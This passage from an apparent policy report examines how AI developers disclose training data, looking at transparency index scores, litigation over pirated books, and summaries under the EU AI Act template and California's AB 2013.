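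Social media companies had a similar problem. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, and the social media reports usually had the same four parts: requests for user information, legal takedown requests, intellectual property, and enforcement of the platform's own rules. But Bommasani and colleagues note that platforms measured the same things differently. This suggests that disclosures can be inconsistent even without lawsuits over training data. The example is imperfect, though, because a platform could also choose the measures that made it look good.

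Missing definitions are a poor explanation for why companies don't disclose information about their data. A company can name a dataset without a standard definition of mid-training, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the properties of their data even though the Transparency Index provided definitions and sample answers.

### Different readers and open questions

Developers include different facts in a system card than in a technical report because the two have different readers. The older templates also leave developers a lot of freedom. For example, a datasheet asks why the dataset was created, and a developer could answer in a sentence or a page. Bommasani and colleagues observe that these templates contain so many questions that organisations differ in which ones they answer. Meta's model card for Llama 2 has most of the recommended headings but skips several of the detailed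 questions under them.

The largest study of how people fill in such documents, by Liang and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Liang's team found model cards for only 44.2% of models, and that the documentation varied greatly in structure and content and often departed from the guidelines. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the study is a better guide to how people treat an optional form than to how a large company writes a system card.

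In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues examined four summaries written for the European Union's form and a Microsoft document that resembled one. In this small sample, developers had filled in the form in noticeably different ways. The researchers thought a more structured form, with more guidance on the expected answers, would have made the documents much easier to assess.

A difference in audience can't explain why two documents of the same kind differ. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra presumably had much the same readers, but only the GPT-5.6 card named the model's broad data sources.

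### Facts in different places

In a large company, one team may run the crawler while others negotiate licences, hire annotators or choose the data mix. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to write their reports for the 2025 index, with up to two more on request, so that staff could collect facts from different teams and check what they were allowed to release. Some facts are held outside the company, so a developer that rents its processors may have to ask the cloud provider how much electricity the processors used.

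This could explain contradictions that benefit nobody, such as IBM's two names for the same spending. If different people wrote the two answers, they may not have noticed the contradiction. But the evidence is indirect, and companies can often find the facts when they try. In 2024, AI21 Labs estimated that training used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. In 2025, it gave no energy figure and pointed to its computing providers' sustainability programmes.

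Collecting the facts takes time, which fits one company's explanation that it was too busy to take part in the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues report that another company didn't see itself as an AI developer, and that a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

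01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA declined, while Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied. The researchers don't say which company gave which reason. None of the three reasons was about lawsuits or competitors, but a company worried about being sued might say it was busy instead.

### Vagueness as protection

The clearest evidence of deliberate vagueness comes from Meta. Meta disclosed that the training data for its first Llama model included Books3, a collection of pirated books. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (Pritt et al., 2025) states that Meta then stopped identifying all its sources. It cites testimony that keeping the datasets for Llama 2 and Llama 3 private was "a decision by our legal department". It also quotes an internal document about LibGen, an online library of pirated books: "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had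 trained on libgen".

Pritt and colleagues were the authors' lawyers, so they chose the quotations that best supported their case. But the judge, Vince Chhabria, reached a similar view of Meta's motives on a narrower question, whether Meta could black out large parts of several court filings. In *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he called Meta's request "preposterous" and found that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to keep useful information from competitors. He cited a Meta employee's warning that news coverage of pirated data could weaken the company's position with regulators.

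None of the first four explanations accounts well for this change. Meta knew the facts, had the words to describe them, and had already published them for a similar audience.

Processing can be as contentious as sources. Meta used a script to remove copyright notices, ISBNs and similar text from the first and last quarter of each book it took from LibGen. Meta said this removed repetitive text and improved the data. Pritt and colleagues argued that Meta also wanted to hide where the books came from, and pointed out that it had left about 12,000 copyright notices in out-of-copyright books. A Meta witness said the step was also meant to stop the model from repeating the notices. If a form asked for the purpose of this step, Meta could truthfully answer "data quality" and leave out any other reason.

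Anthropic was secretive about a project to buy books, cut off their spines and scan the pages. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, reproduces a Washington Post report on an internal planning document that includes the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Landymore, in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, treats this as evidence that the company feared a public backlash. That may be right, but the sentence doesn't give a reason. Anthropic may also have worried about legal risk, since no court had ruled on the project when it grew in early 2024, or about competitors copying the idea. According to the podcast Post Reports, a judge later ruled that the scanning was fair use, meaning US copyright law allowed it without permission.

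In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but he didn't excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that August to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement therefore stemmed from how the company had obtained some of its books, which a detailed account of data acquisition would reveal.

Even a developer that has never used pirated books has reason to be careful about disclosing its sources. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in *Kadrey* two days after the *Bartz* ruling, but both decisions are narrow and depend on the facts of the case, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025). One argument in *Kadrey* was that AI models could flood the market with competing books. The court took this argument seriously but found that the plaintiffs hadn't made the case for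 it, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Other plaintiffs might do better. More than 80 copyright suits are pending against AI companies, according to the AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and any of the plaintiffs could use a list of sources as evidence.

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may therefore find it rational to break a disclosure law. They put California's maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's settlement was 600,000 times that amount.

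### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers also have reasons for secrecy other than hiding wrongdoing. Working out the data mix is expensive. IBM apparently spent about $4 million on it for a fairly small model, and the K2 Team trained 99 small models to compare three candidate mixes. A developer that published its final mix would give competitors the result for free. xAI has sued California over its disclosure law, partly to protect trade secrets.

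Wan and colleagues quote Anthropic as withholding information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons. It cites the risk of attacks through its training data, and argues that competitors could work out how it built a model by combining the amount of computing power with the model's size, its design and a summary of its data. Each fact might be harmless alone, so it isn't enough to ask whether a single answer would reveal a secret.

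Competition probably matters a great deal, because developers are also secretive about things that have little to do with copyright. Details about computing, such as how much water a data centre used, would be little help to a novelist suing over a pirated book. Yet companies averaged 26% on the index's questions about computing, lower than their 31% on data acquisition. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on computing.

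The security argument makes sense for vendors' names, but it is weak for pay rates and many other facts. Knowing that 3% of the data was Spanish, for example, wouldn't help an attacker much. Google and Anthropic also disclosed enough about how they prevent model theft to earn the index's point, so they evidently think they can describe some security measures safely.

Secrecy explains missing and vague answers better than it explains incompatible ones. IBM and Writer both published figures for what their models cost, but the figures don't match. If the companies had wanted to hide the cost, they could have published nothing, as the other 11 companies did.

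### Do the index scores show that companies have a choice?

Wan and colleagues accept that lawsuits and competition discourage openness, but argue that these pressures can't explain why companies differ so much. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The other companies' scores still ranged from 0% to 90% in every large group of indicators about these resources, the researchers write. They conclude that "organizational choice" is a core factor.

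Their own results don't fully support this. The range is as wide as they say for data acquisition and computing. But for data properties, meaning the size and contents of the data, IBM is the only company that disclosed nearly everything. The next highest score was Writer's 40%, well below the 90% they describe.

The companies also face different pressures:

- **Customers.** The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points on the resources used to build a model as the others. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its legal risk, so it has reason to ask about the data. IBM advertises Granite as trustworthy and contrasts it with models trained on pirated data.
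- **Competitors.** IBM's answers cover a model with 8 billion parameters, which is unlikely to worry the largest developers. The models thought to have used the most computing power are also the ones whose developers disclose least about it.
- **Data sources.** IBM could name FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which anyone can download. A developer that had used LibGen would be giving evidence to people who might sue it.

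Companies still have some choice about what they disclose. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, but it scored 17% on data acquisition and 0% on data properties. So selling to businesses probably gives a company more reason to be open, but doesn't ensure that it will be. IBM's perfect score shows that a company in its position can answer the questions, but not that OpenAI could do so as easily.

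And since the scores measure only how much companies disclosed, they can't show that a company chose incompatible categories.

### Two tests

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing developers that have little to hide, and by comparing what one developer tells different audiences about the same model. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Descriptions by fully open developers | One model, two audiences |
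|---|---|---|
| Different pipelines | Differ only where the methods differ | The same facts each time |
| Missing definitions | Differ even for the same step | Terms change without a clear pattern |
| Different readers | Similar within one type of document | Different topics and detail, but no contradictions |
| Facts in different places | Consistent if one small team writes everything | Gaps and contradictions that benefit nobody |
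| Vagueness as protection | Specific, with few gaps | Less detail wherever the risk is higher |

Open developers use different categories. The teams behind Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon all published long technical reports, but they put the boundaries of mid-training in different places. The K2 Team even described the same synthetic data figure in two ways.

Open developers also differ when they fill in the same form. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face, in its summary for SmolLM3, omitted the field for publicly available models that generated synthetic data and put that information in the next field. SpeakLeash referred readers to research papers for its list of public datasets. Neither seems to have been hiding anything. These are only a few cases, and open developers also train on copyrighted web pages, so they face some legal risk. But the cases are good evidence that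 disclosures would be inconsistent even if every developer wanted to be open.

There is less evidence for the second test, and it is mixed. OpenAI's long European summary for GPT-6 Astra shows that the company had the facts, so scattered knowledge can't explain the single sentence in the system card. OpenAI may have been protecting itself by publishing only what the law required, or it may have seen no need to repeat information that was already public.

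Alibaba's case looks more like an accident. If it did leave Qwen3's synthetic pre-training data out of its later statement, it hid very little, because it had already reported using that data in a publication for researchers.

A better version of this test would compare two documents that the law requires a developer to publish about the same model, because the developer couldn't leave either one almost empty. Developers that sell in both Europe and California now have to write such documents.

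## Has the European Union's common template made disclosures comparable?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This public summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Because every developer must now answer the same questions, readers can compare some broad facts, such as whether a company trained on its users' data. They still can't compare amounts, and many developers leave out names and details that the template calls for.

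### The duty and its dates

Lawmakers wanted the summary to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Blankvoort and colleagues note that lawmakers asked for a document that was "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The AI Office consulted the public in the summer of 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The template followed on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template's aim as "a common minimal baseline", so developers may disclose more.

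The duty took effect in stages:

- Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary for each new model they put on the EU market.
- Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to enforce this.
- By 2 August 2027, developers must also publish summaries for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

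### What developers have to fill in

The template is a six-page Word document in three parts: general information, data sources and data processing.

In the first part of the template, developers identify the model and tick a size band for each medium it was trained on. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Developers have to count the data after pre-processing and before training. The instructions for this remain in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of its open model Apertus.

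This rule settles much of the earlier confusion about size. The imaginary developer Alder would have to report the 12 trillion tokens it kept, not the 40 trillion it gathered or the 18 trillion its model processed. But the form has no field for the tokeniser. Birch kept the same text but counted 9.6 trillion tokens with a different tokeniser, so it would tick the middle band while Alder ticked the top one.

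The bands are also very wide. The middle one covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top one has no upper limit. When Maynard compared 11 summaries, six were in the top band and five were in the middle. The top band included both GPT-5.5 and a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

In the second part, developers report six types of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and anything else. They should put each dataset only under the most relevant heading, except for synthetic data, which has its own rules. This prevents the double counting that would have made Birch's shares add up to 130%, but developers can still disagree about which heading is most relevant.

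Each source type has its own follow-up fields. Developers name their large public datasets, their crawlers, and any models on the market that generated synthetic data. They also have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled. The scope of this requirement caused confusion from the start, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. Developers don't have to give the share of data from each source. As Maynard observes, a company that trained almost entirely on licensed data would tick the same box as one that licensed a single dataset.

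The third part, "data processing aspects", is much narrower than its title suggests. In it, developers describe how they remove illegal content and how they respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. EU copyright law lets developers copy material for this kind of automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Deduplication, quality filtering, rewriting and mixing have no fields of their own, so developers can describe them only in an optional box at the end. IBM could complete this part without mentioning most of the eight processing steps it described to the Transparency Index.

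Open Future had proposed a blueprint for the template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomed the template's source categories, which follow its own, and the scope, which runs from pre-training to post-training. Developers report on all phases together, which avoids disputes about where mid-training begins, but readers can't tell which phase used which data. Open Future's main complaint was that the AI Office had replaced precise figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges.

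### Four summaries side by side

The table compares five fields in four summaries from July to September 2026. The first column comes from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the third from Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| Field | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
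| Size of text data | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Common Crawl | Sectors such as law and education, no names | 18 named datasets |
| Most relevant crawled domains | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org | Types of site | Sectors such as law and education | Not given |
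| User data | Yes for the model, yes for other products | No for the model, yes for other products | Data from Google products, including Gemini chats | No for both |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Types of model, no names | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly others | Not given |

Some differences between the disclosures reflect differences in the data itself. The Swiss institute reports using no user data, while all three companies used some. It also reports no commercial licences, while Anthropic reports having them. These are clear answers to the same questions. Before the template, readers would have had to guess at them from phrases like "proprietary mix".

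The two fields on user data are less clear. One covers interactions with "the AI model" and the other the developer's other services. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. Anthropic answered yes to both and described chats and coding sessions, so the two companies seem to have used much the same kind of data. OpenAI probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public had not yet used. Anthropic may have read the phrase more broadly, or counted its employees' use of unreleased versions, which it mentions in the same section.

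The wording has already misled a careful reader. Maynard took OpenAI's answers to mean that it had used data from its products but not "model-interaction logs", even though a ChatGPT conversation is a record of someone interacting with an OpenAI model.

Maynard considers medium type the clearest distinction in the summaries, but it also depends partly on how developers fill in the form. Anthropic marks audio as not applicable, yet reports that some of its synthetic data came from speech-to-text models. OpenAI reports more than a million hours of audio, "represented in part through transcripts". A transcribed podcast might therefore count as audio for OpenAI and as synthetic text for Anthropic.

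On synthetic data, OpenAI gives the most informative answer because it names three models, though it also mentions unnamed "internal and third-party models". Anthropic lists only categories (speech-to-text, language and vision-language models). Google names the publicly available Gemini 3 family, which is also the family the summary covers. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in that family, so it could hardly have been trained on data from Gemini 3 models that were already public. The answer makes more sense for later members such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but readers cannot tell which members it applies to.

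The Swiss National AI Institute ticked yes for both synthetic data and crawling but gave no details of either. All 18 datasets it names come from other organisations, and Maynard recorded no crawling by the institute in the summary for the first Apertus. The institute may have started crawling, counted Common Crawl's crawler as working on its behalf, or ticked the wrong box. In other respects, its summary is far more detailed than the companies'. It identifies the tokeniser behind its figure of 17 trillion tokens and describes the contents and licence of each named dataset, so a reader can look up much of the data.

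The disclosed dates are hard to compare. The form has a field for the latest date on which the developer collected data, but Google and the Swiss institute both gave a knowledge cut-off, which is roughly the date at which a model's knowledge of the world ends. Google gave January 2025 for a family that includes models released well into 2026. A developer can collect or create training examples long after the knowledge cut-off, so the latest collection date could be much later. OpenAI wrote that "some data" was collected "no later than 6 August 2026", which would be true of almost any dataset that existed by then.

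OpenAI also gave different crawling periods for two models. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported approximately March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated five weeks earlier, gives 2018 to December 2025. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it can't have crawled pages in 2013 itself. It may have included another organisation's crawls or used the pages' own dates rather than the dates they were crawled. Most of the other wording in the two summaries is identical, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI added older data for GPT-6 Astra or calculated the period differently.

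Developers also put information on processing in different places. OpenAI mentions deduplication in its description of public datasets. Google mentions it under copyright opt-outs, because it copied a paragraph there from its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google also made the commitment in that paragraph slightly weaker. The model card, which Google publishes voluntarily, says processing "involves, on a case-by-case basis" the removal of harmful content, but the legally required summary says it "may" involve this.

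### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a method for judging how well developers complete the form. The method uses 242 metrics, such as whether a developer gives its name and whether that name identifies a specific legal entity. An evaluator scores each metric as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the result by a weight. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness contribute to a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension to a usefulness score, which reflects whether people could act on the information.

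The researchers found only five documents to assess in January 2026:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

Phi-4 received its low score for a document that Microsoft hadn't labelled as a public summary. Microsoft had released the model before August 2025, so it had until 2027 to publish one. But the researchers had good reason to mark the content down, because Microsoft filled in a field about whether it used public data by writing that it follows all laws on personal information.

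The weights are subjective. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which hosts the project, says in its *Methodology* that the researchers set them between 1 and 25 according to how important they thought each piece of information was. The lab points out that this is accepted practice in quality assessment, and some choice of weights is unavoidable. But a publisher who cared mainly about crawled domains could reasonably choose different weights and get a different ranking.

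Bielik's grade also depends on how the section scores are combined. The paper describes the overall score as the average of the section scores. Bielik's eight transparency scores average 93.2%, which would be an A, but its published score is 88.02%, a B+. According to the lab's website, the evaluator instead divides the total points by the maximum possible. That probably explains the gap, since sections with more points then count for more.

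One person scored each summary, and a second person then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but that is weaker evidence of reliability than the agreement between independent scorers in the Transparency Index.

The scores also don't measure whether a summary is true. The evaluators assume that answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them, so a developer that falsely denied using personal data would probably lose no points. Developers with simple sources also have less to explain. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in all its sections on data sources, partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little more than a yes and a list of media.

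### From five summaries to 80

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not use the template. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not reply. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary.

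This seems to have changed because enforcement was approaching. Developers are supposed to complete the form before they put a model on the EU market. Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. OpenAI's first version for GPT-5.5 came three months after release and four days before enforcement began. The companies were on time for newer models. Anthropic dated its Claude Opus 5 summary the day of release, and OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary the day before release.

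The AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of them, and the other 16 are still under evaluation. Nearly three quarters of the 64 received a C or C+ for transparency, including all the graded summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The best grades mostly went to smaller or public-interest developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

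For the four summaries compared above, the grades are as follows:

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |

These grades are a reasonable guide to how thoroughly a developer completed the form, but not to whether a particular reader will find the information they need. Google received a better usefulness grade than OpenAI, but a reader looking for the name of a public dataset, or of the models that generated the synthetic data for a specific model, would learn more from OpenAI.

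The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it could find none. Four are from IBM's Granite range and two are from Writer. IBM and Writer scored highest for disclosing data properties in the 2025 Transparency Index, so a company that answers a researcher's questionnaire evidently won't always publish the European form.

The figure of 46 is uncertain, and the lab calls its analysis preliminary. One problem is that a single summary can cover several models. The lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but Google names it among the models that its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers. The list also includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which launched in April 2025 and so would normally have until 2027 to publish a summary. The list may also be too short, since two major Chinese developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, appear neither on it nor among the published summaries.

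Other Chinese developers have begun to publish summaries. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

### Recurring faults

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes faults found across many developers. Several involve missing information. The form has a field for the most relevant domains, but the lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Reddit users can't tell from Anthropic's summaries whether the site was a source. Mistral and others didn't name their crawlers, so site owners don't know which ones to block.

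Most developers name Common Crawl but not the version they used. Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections of pages, each with its own identifier. A website owner who knew the identifier could search that collection for their pages. Without it, they can find out that their pages appeared in Common Crawl at some point, but not whether a developer copied them from it. Two developers that both report "Common Crawl" may also have used collections from different years with few pages in common.

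In other cases, the scope is unclear. Google covers at least eight models in one summary, although they differ in size, purpose and release date. OpenAI states that its GPT-5.5 disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without naming those releases. It published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it is a modified version of Luna, but outsiders don't know how the two are related. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

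Vague verbs cause a similar problem. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, and OpenAI wrote that its measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. These statements would be true whether or not the companies used those methods, so readers can't use them to compare what each company did for the model in question.

Finally, the summaries are hard to find. Developers must publish them alongside the model, but nobody keeps an official register. OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page about the AI Act, which is separate from its model documentation. Maynard found summaries in five formats, including PDFs, a plain text file and an interactive web page from which the answers had to be extracted by hand. Both Maynard and the lab spent considerable effort finding out which developers had published a summary, which anyone could look up immediately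 in a register.

The form's designers are partly responsible for these problems. Blankvoort and colleagues had trouble working out the ideal answer for many fields, and they didn't know why the Commission had chosen some fields and not others. But unclear instructions can't explain everything, since a developer that answers ".com, .org, and .net" when a field calls for domain names has not plausibly misunderstood the question.

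Of the four developers that the researchers contacted in early 2026, only the team behind Apertus replied. The team, which releases its training data, accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The summary for version 1.5 nevertheless received a lower transparency grade than the first, B+ instead of A. In its evaluation, *Apertus v1.5*, the AI Accountability Lab notes that details about crawlers are missing but considers the rest of the summary largely up to the same standard.

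### Enforcement so far

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered security, safety and copyright. She didn't name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a copyright holder who finds a summary inadequate can now report it.

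The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, states that the AI Office is investigating whether developers comply with the rules on summaries. Safety has recently received more attention than the summaries. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Published reports up to early December mention no fine for a missing or inadequate summary.

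The Commission has reserved the right to review the template in light of experience, but it could fix several of the faults without changing the text. The template already has fields for domains, crawler names and the models used to generate synthetic data, and the AI Office can press developers to fill them in. A developer could also give the missing details to the AI Office privately, which would let regulators, but not the public, compare pipelines.

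## What has California's law produced without a template?

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers many of the same subjects as the European form, but developers design the document themselves. One stated aim of the bill, quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, was to let people "compare competing systems and services". So far the largest companies have mostly published short, general descriptions that cover all their systems in one document. Anthropic and OpenAI gave more specific answers on the European form.

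### Twelve topics and no form

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system, free or paid, for public use in California, and it has no minimum company size. Developers had to post documentation for systems released since January 2022, and they must do the same before each new release or major update, including one made by fine-tuning.

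The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" on 12 topics, which fall into four groups:

- where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and when the developer first used it
- what it contains: the number and types of data points, and whether it includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
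- what the developer did to it: whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether it used synthetic data generation
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose

Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence and national security systems available only to the federal government.

The law sets no standard units and doesn't define "data point." xAI asked a court to block the law in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), complaining that the term could mean anything from a byte to a broad category of data. A developer could therefore report very different numbers for the same text. For example, the web text that the K2 Team graded for quality came to 7.75 billion documents, or 6.75 trillion tokens, and the second number is about 870 times the first.

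The law also leaves unclear which datasets the summary must cover. It defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, but requires the summary to cover datasets used in a system's "development". xAI says that developers use far more datasets in development than in training. A developer that tried a dataset in a small experiment and then dropped it could reasonably list the dataset or leave it out.

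Even the question about synthetic data allows different answers. The law defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data that shares some statistical characteristics with "seed data". Invented patient records modelled on real ones fit this definition, but a model's long solution to a maths problem fits less well, because the solution may have little in common with the problem statistically. Two developers that train on such solutions could disagree about whether the definition applies.

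Some of this looseness came from compromise. Shen and colleagues found that lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill was vague and exposed trade secrets. Lawmakers later allowed general ranges for the number of data points. They kept the phrase "but not limited to", which lobbyists had also called too vague, so the 12 topics are a minimum.

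AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### What the companies published

OpenAI's document covers its systems in general, and Anthropic's covers Claude models in general. Google has a single short statement for all its generative AI services, which Shen and colleagues say range from Ads and Pixel to Search, YouTube and Gemini. xAI included what it calls a "high-level, limited disclosure" in a broader document dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California.

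Thinking Machines Lab published a page of training data documentation in July 2026 with Inkling, its first model with downloadable weights. The passages Willison quotes in *67 posts tagged “training-data”* closely follow the topics in California's law, but they refer to the company's "AI services" and not to Inkling in particular.

A statement about many systems has to be true of all of them, which encourages vague wording. Google states that some of its datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information. That clearly answers the question in the law for Google as a whole, but Gemini users can't tell whether it applies to Gemini.

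On sources, the companies give broad categories:

| Company | Sources |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, synthetic data |
| Anthropic | Public internet content, third parties, labelling services, users who opted in, internal generation |
| xAI | Public internet data and third-party material, among others |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public internet content, public data repositories, third parties |

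OpenAI's sentence about sources is nearly identical to the one it gave the Transparency Index for o3, which did not clearly mention synthetic data. In its California disclosure, OpenAI adds, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The most likely reason is that the law explicitly requires developers to address synthetic data, although OpenAI may also have begun to use more of it in the meantime.

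Anthropic's disclosure may leave out a source. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston points out that it doesn't mention the company's project to buy and scan books. Anthropic could have counted the scans as third-party data if a contractor did the work, but most readers wouldn't guess that.

Johnston also thinks Anthropic should have listed the pirated books it downloaded, but that is less certain. Anthropic said in its copyright settlement that it hadn't used the pirated copies covered by the agreement to train its commercial models, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Willison. If so, whether it should have listed them depends on whether a dataset it acquired but didn't use for those models was part of their "development".

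On the number of data points, Anthropic writes that Claude models are trained on "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Thinking Machines gave a much more useful figure of 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video when it released Inkling. That launch announcement was a better source for the size of the data than the separate training data documentation, in which Willison found "almost nothing of interest".

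Developers have to report only whether they cleaned or processed their data, and why. OpenAI describes taking steps to reduce personal information in its datasets. It had earlier given the Transparency Index the same purpose and received no points for it, but the answer fits California's easier question reasonably well. Someone comparing companies still wouldn't learn whether OpenAI removes duplicates or how it judges data quality.

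Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three they examined, with some information on processing. Johnston agrees that it may be the best of its kind but argues that it falls short of the legal minimum. For example, the law requires the dates when datasets were first used, and Johnston couldn't find any. Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card for the collection period, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public model at the time, didn't give one.

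An AI detector classified the whole document as machine-written. Johnston then gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary developer that followed standard industry practice. Some of the results had phrases almost identical to Anthropic's. This suggests that someone with no inside knowledge could have written much of the document, but it doesn't show that the contents are wrong. If Anthropic did use Claude to draft the text, we would expect similar phrasing even if employees checked every fact.

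### The same company under two laws

Anthropic has answered both California's and Europe's questions. The closest comparison is between its California document, as Johnston found it at the time of Claude Opus 4.7, and its later European summary for Claude Opus 5.

| Subject | Californian document | European summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Claude models in general | Claude Opus 5 |
| Amount of data | "billions of tokens", including images and multimedia | Over 10 trillion tokens of text |
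| Public data | Public internet content | Common Crawl, unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, and pages from Anthropic's crawler |
| User data | Contributions from users who opted in | Chats and coding sessions |
| Generated data | "internal generation" | Synthetic data from language, vision-language and speech-to-text models |

The two figures for size are compatible, because 10 trillion is 10,000 billion, but a reader who saw "billions" would not expect that much text. California let Anthropic choose its own range, while the European form offered three bands, only one of which was correct.

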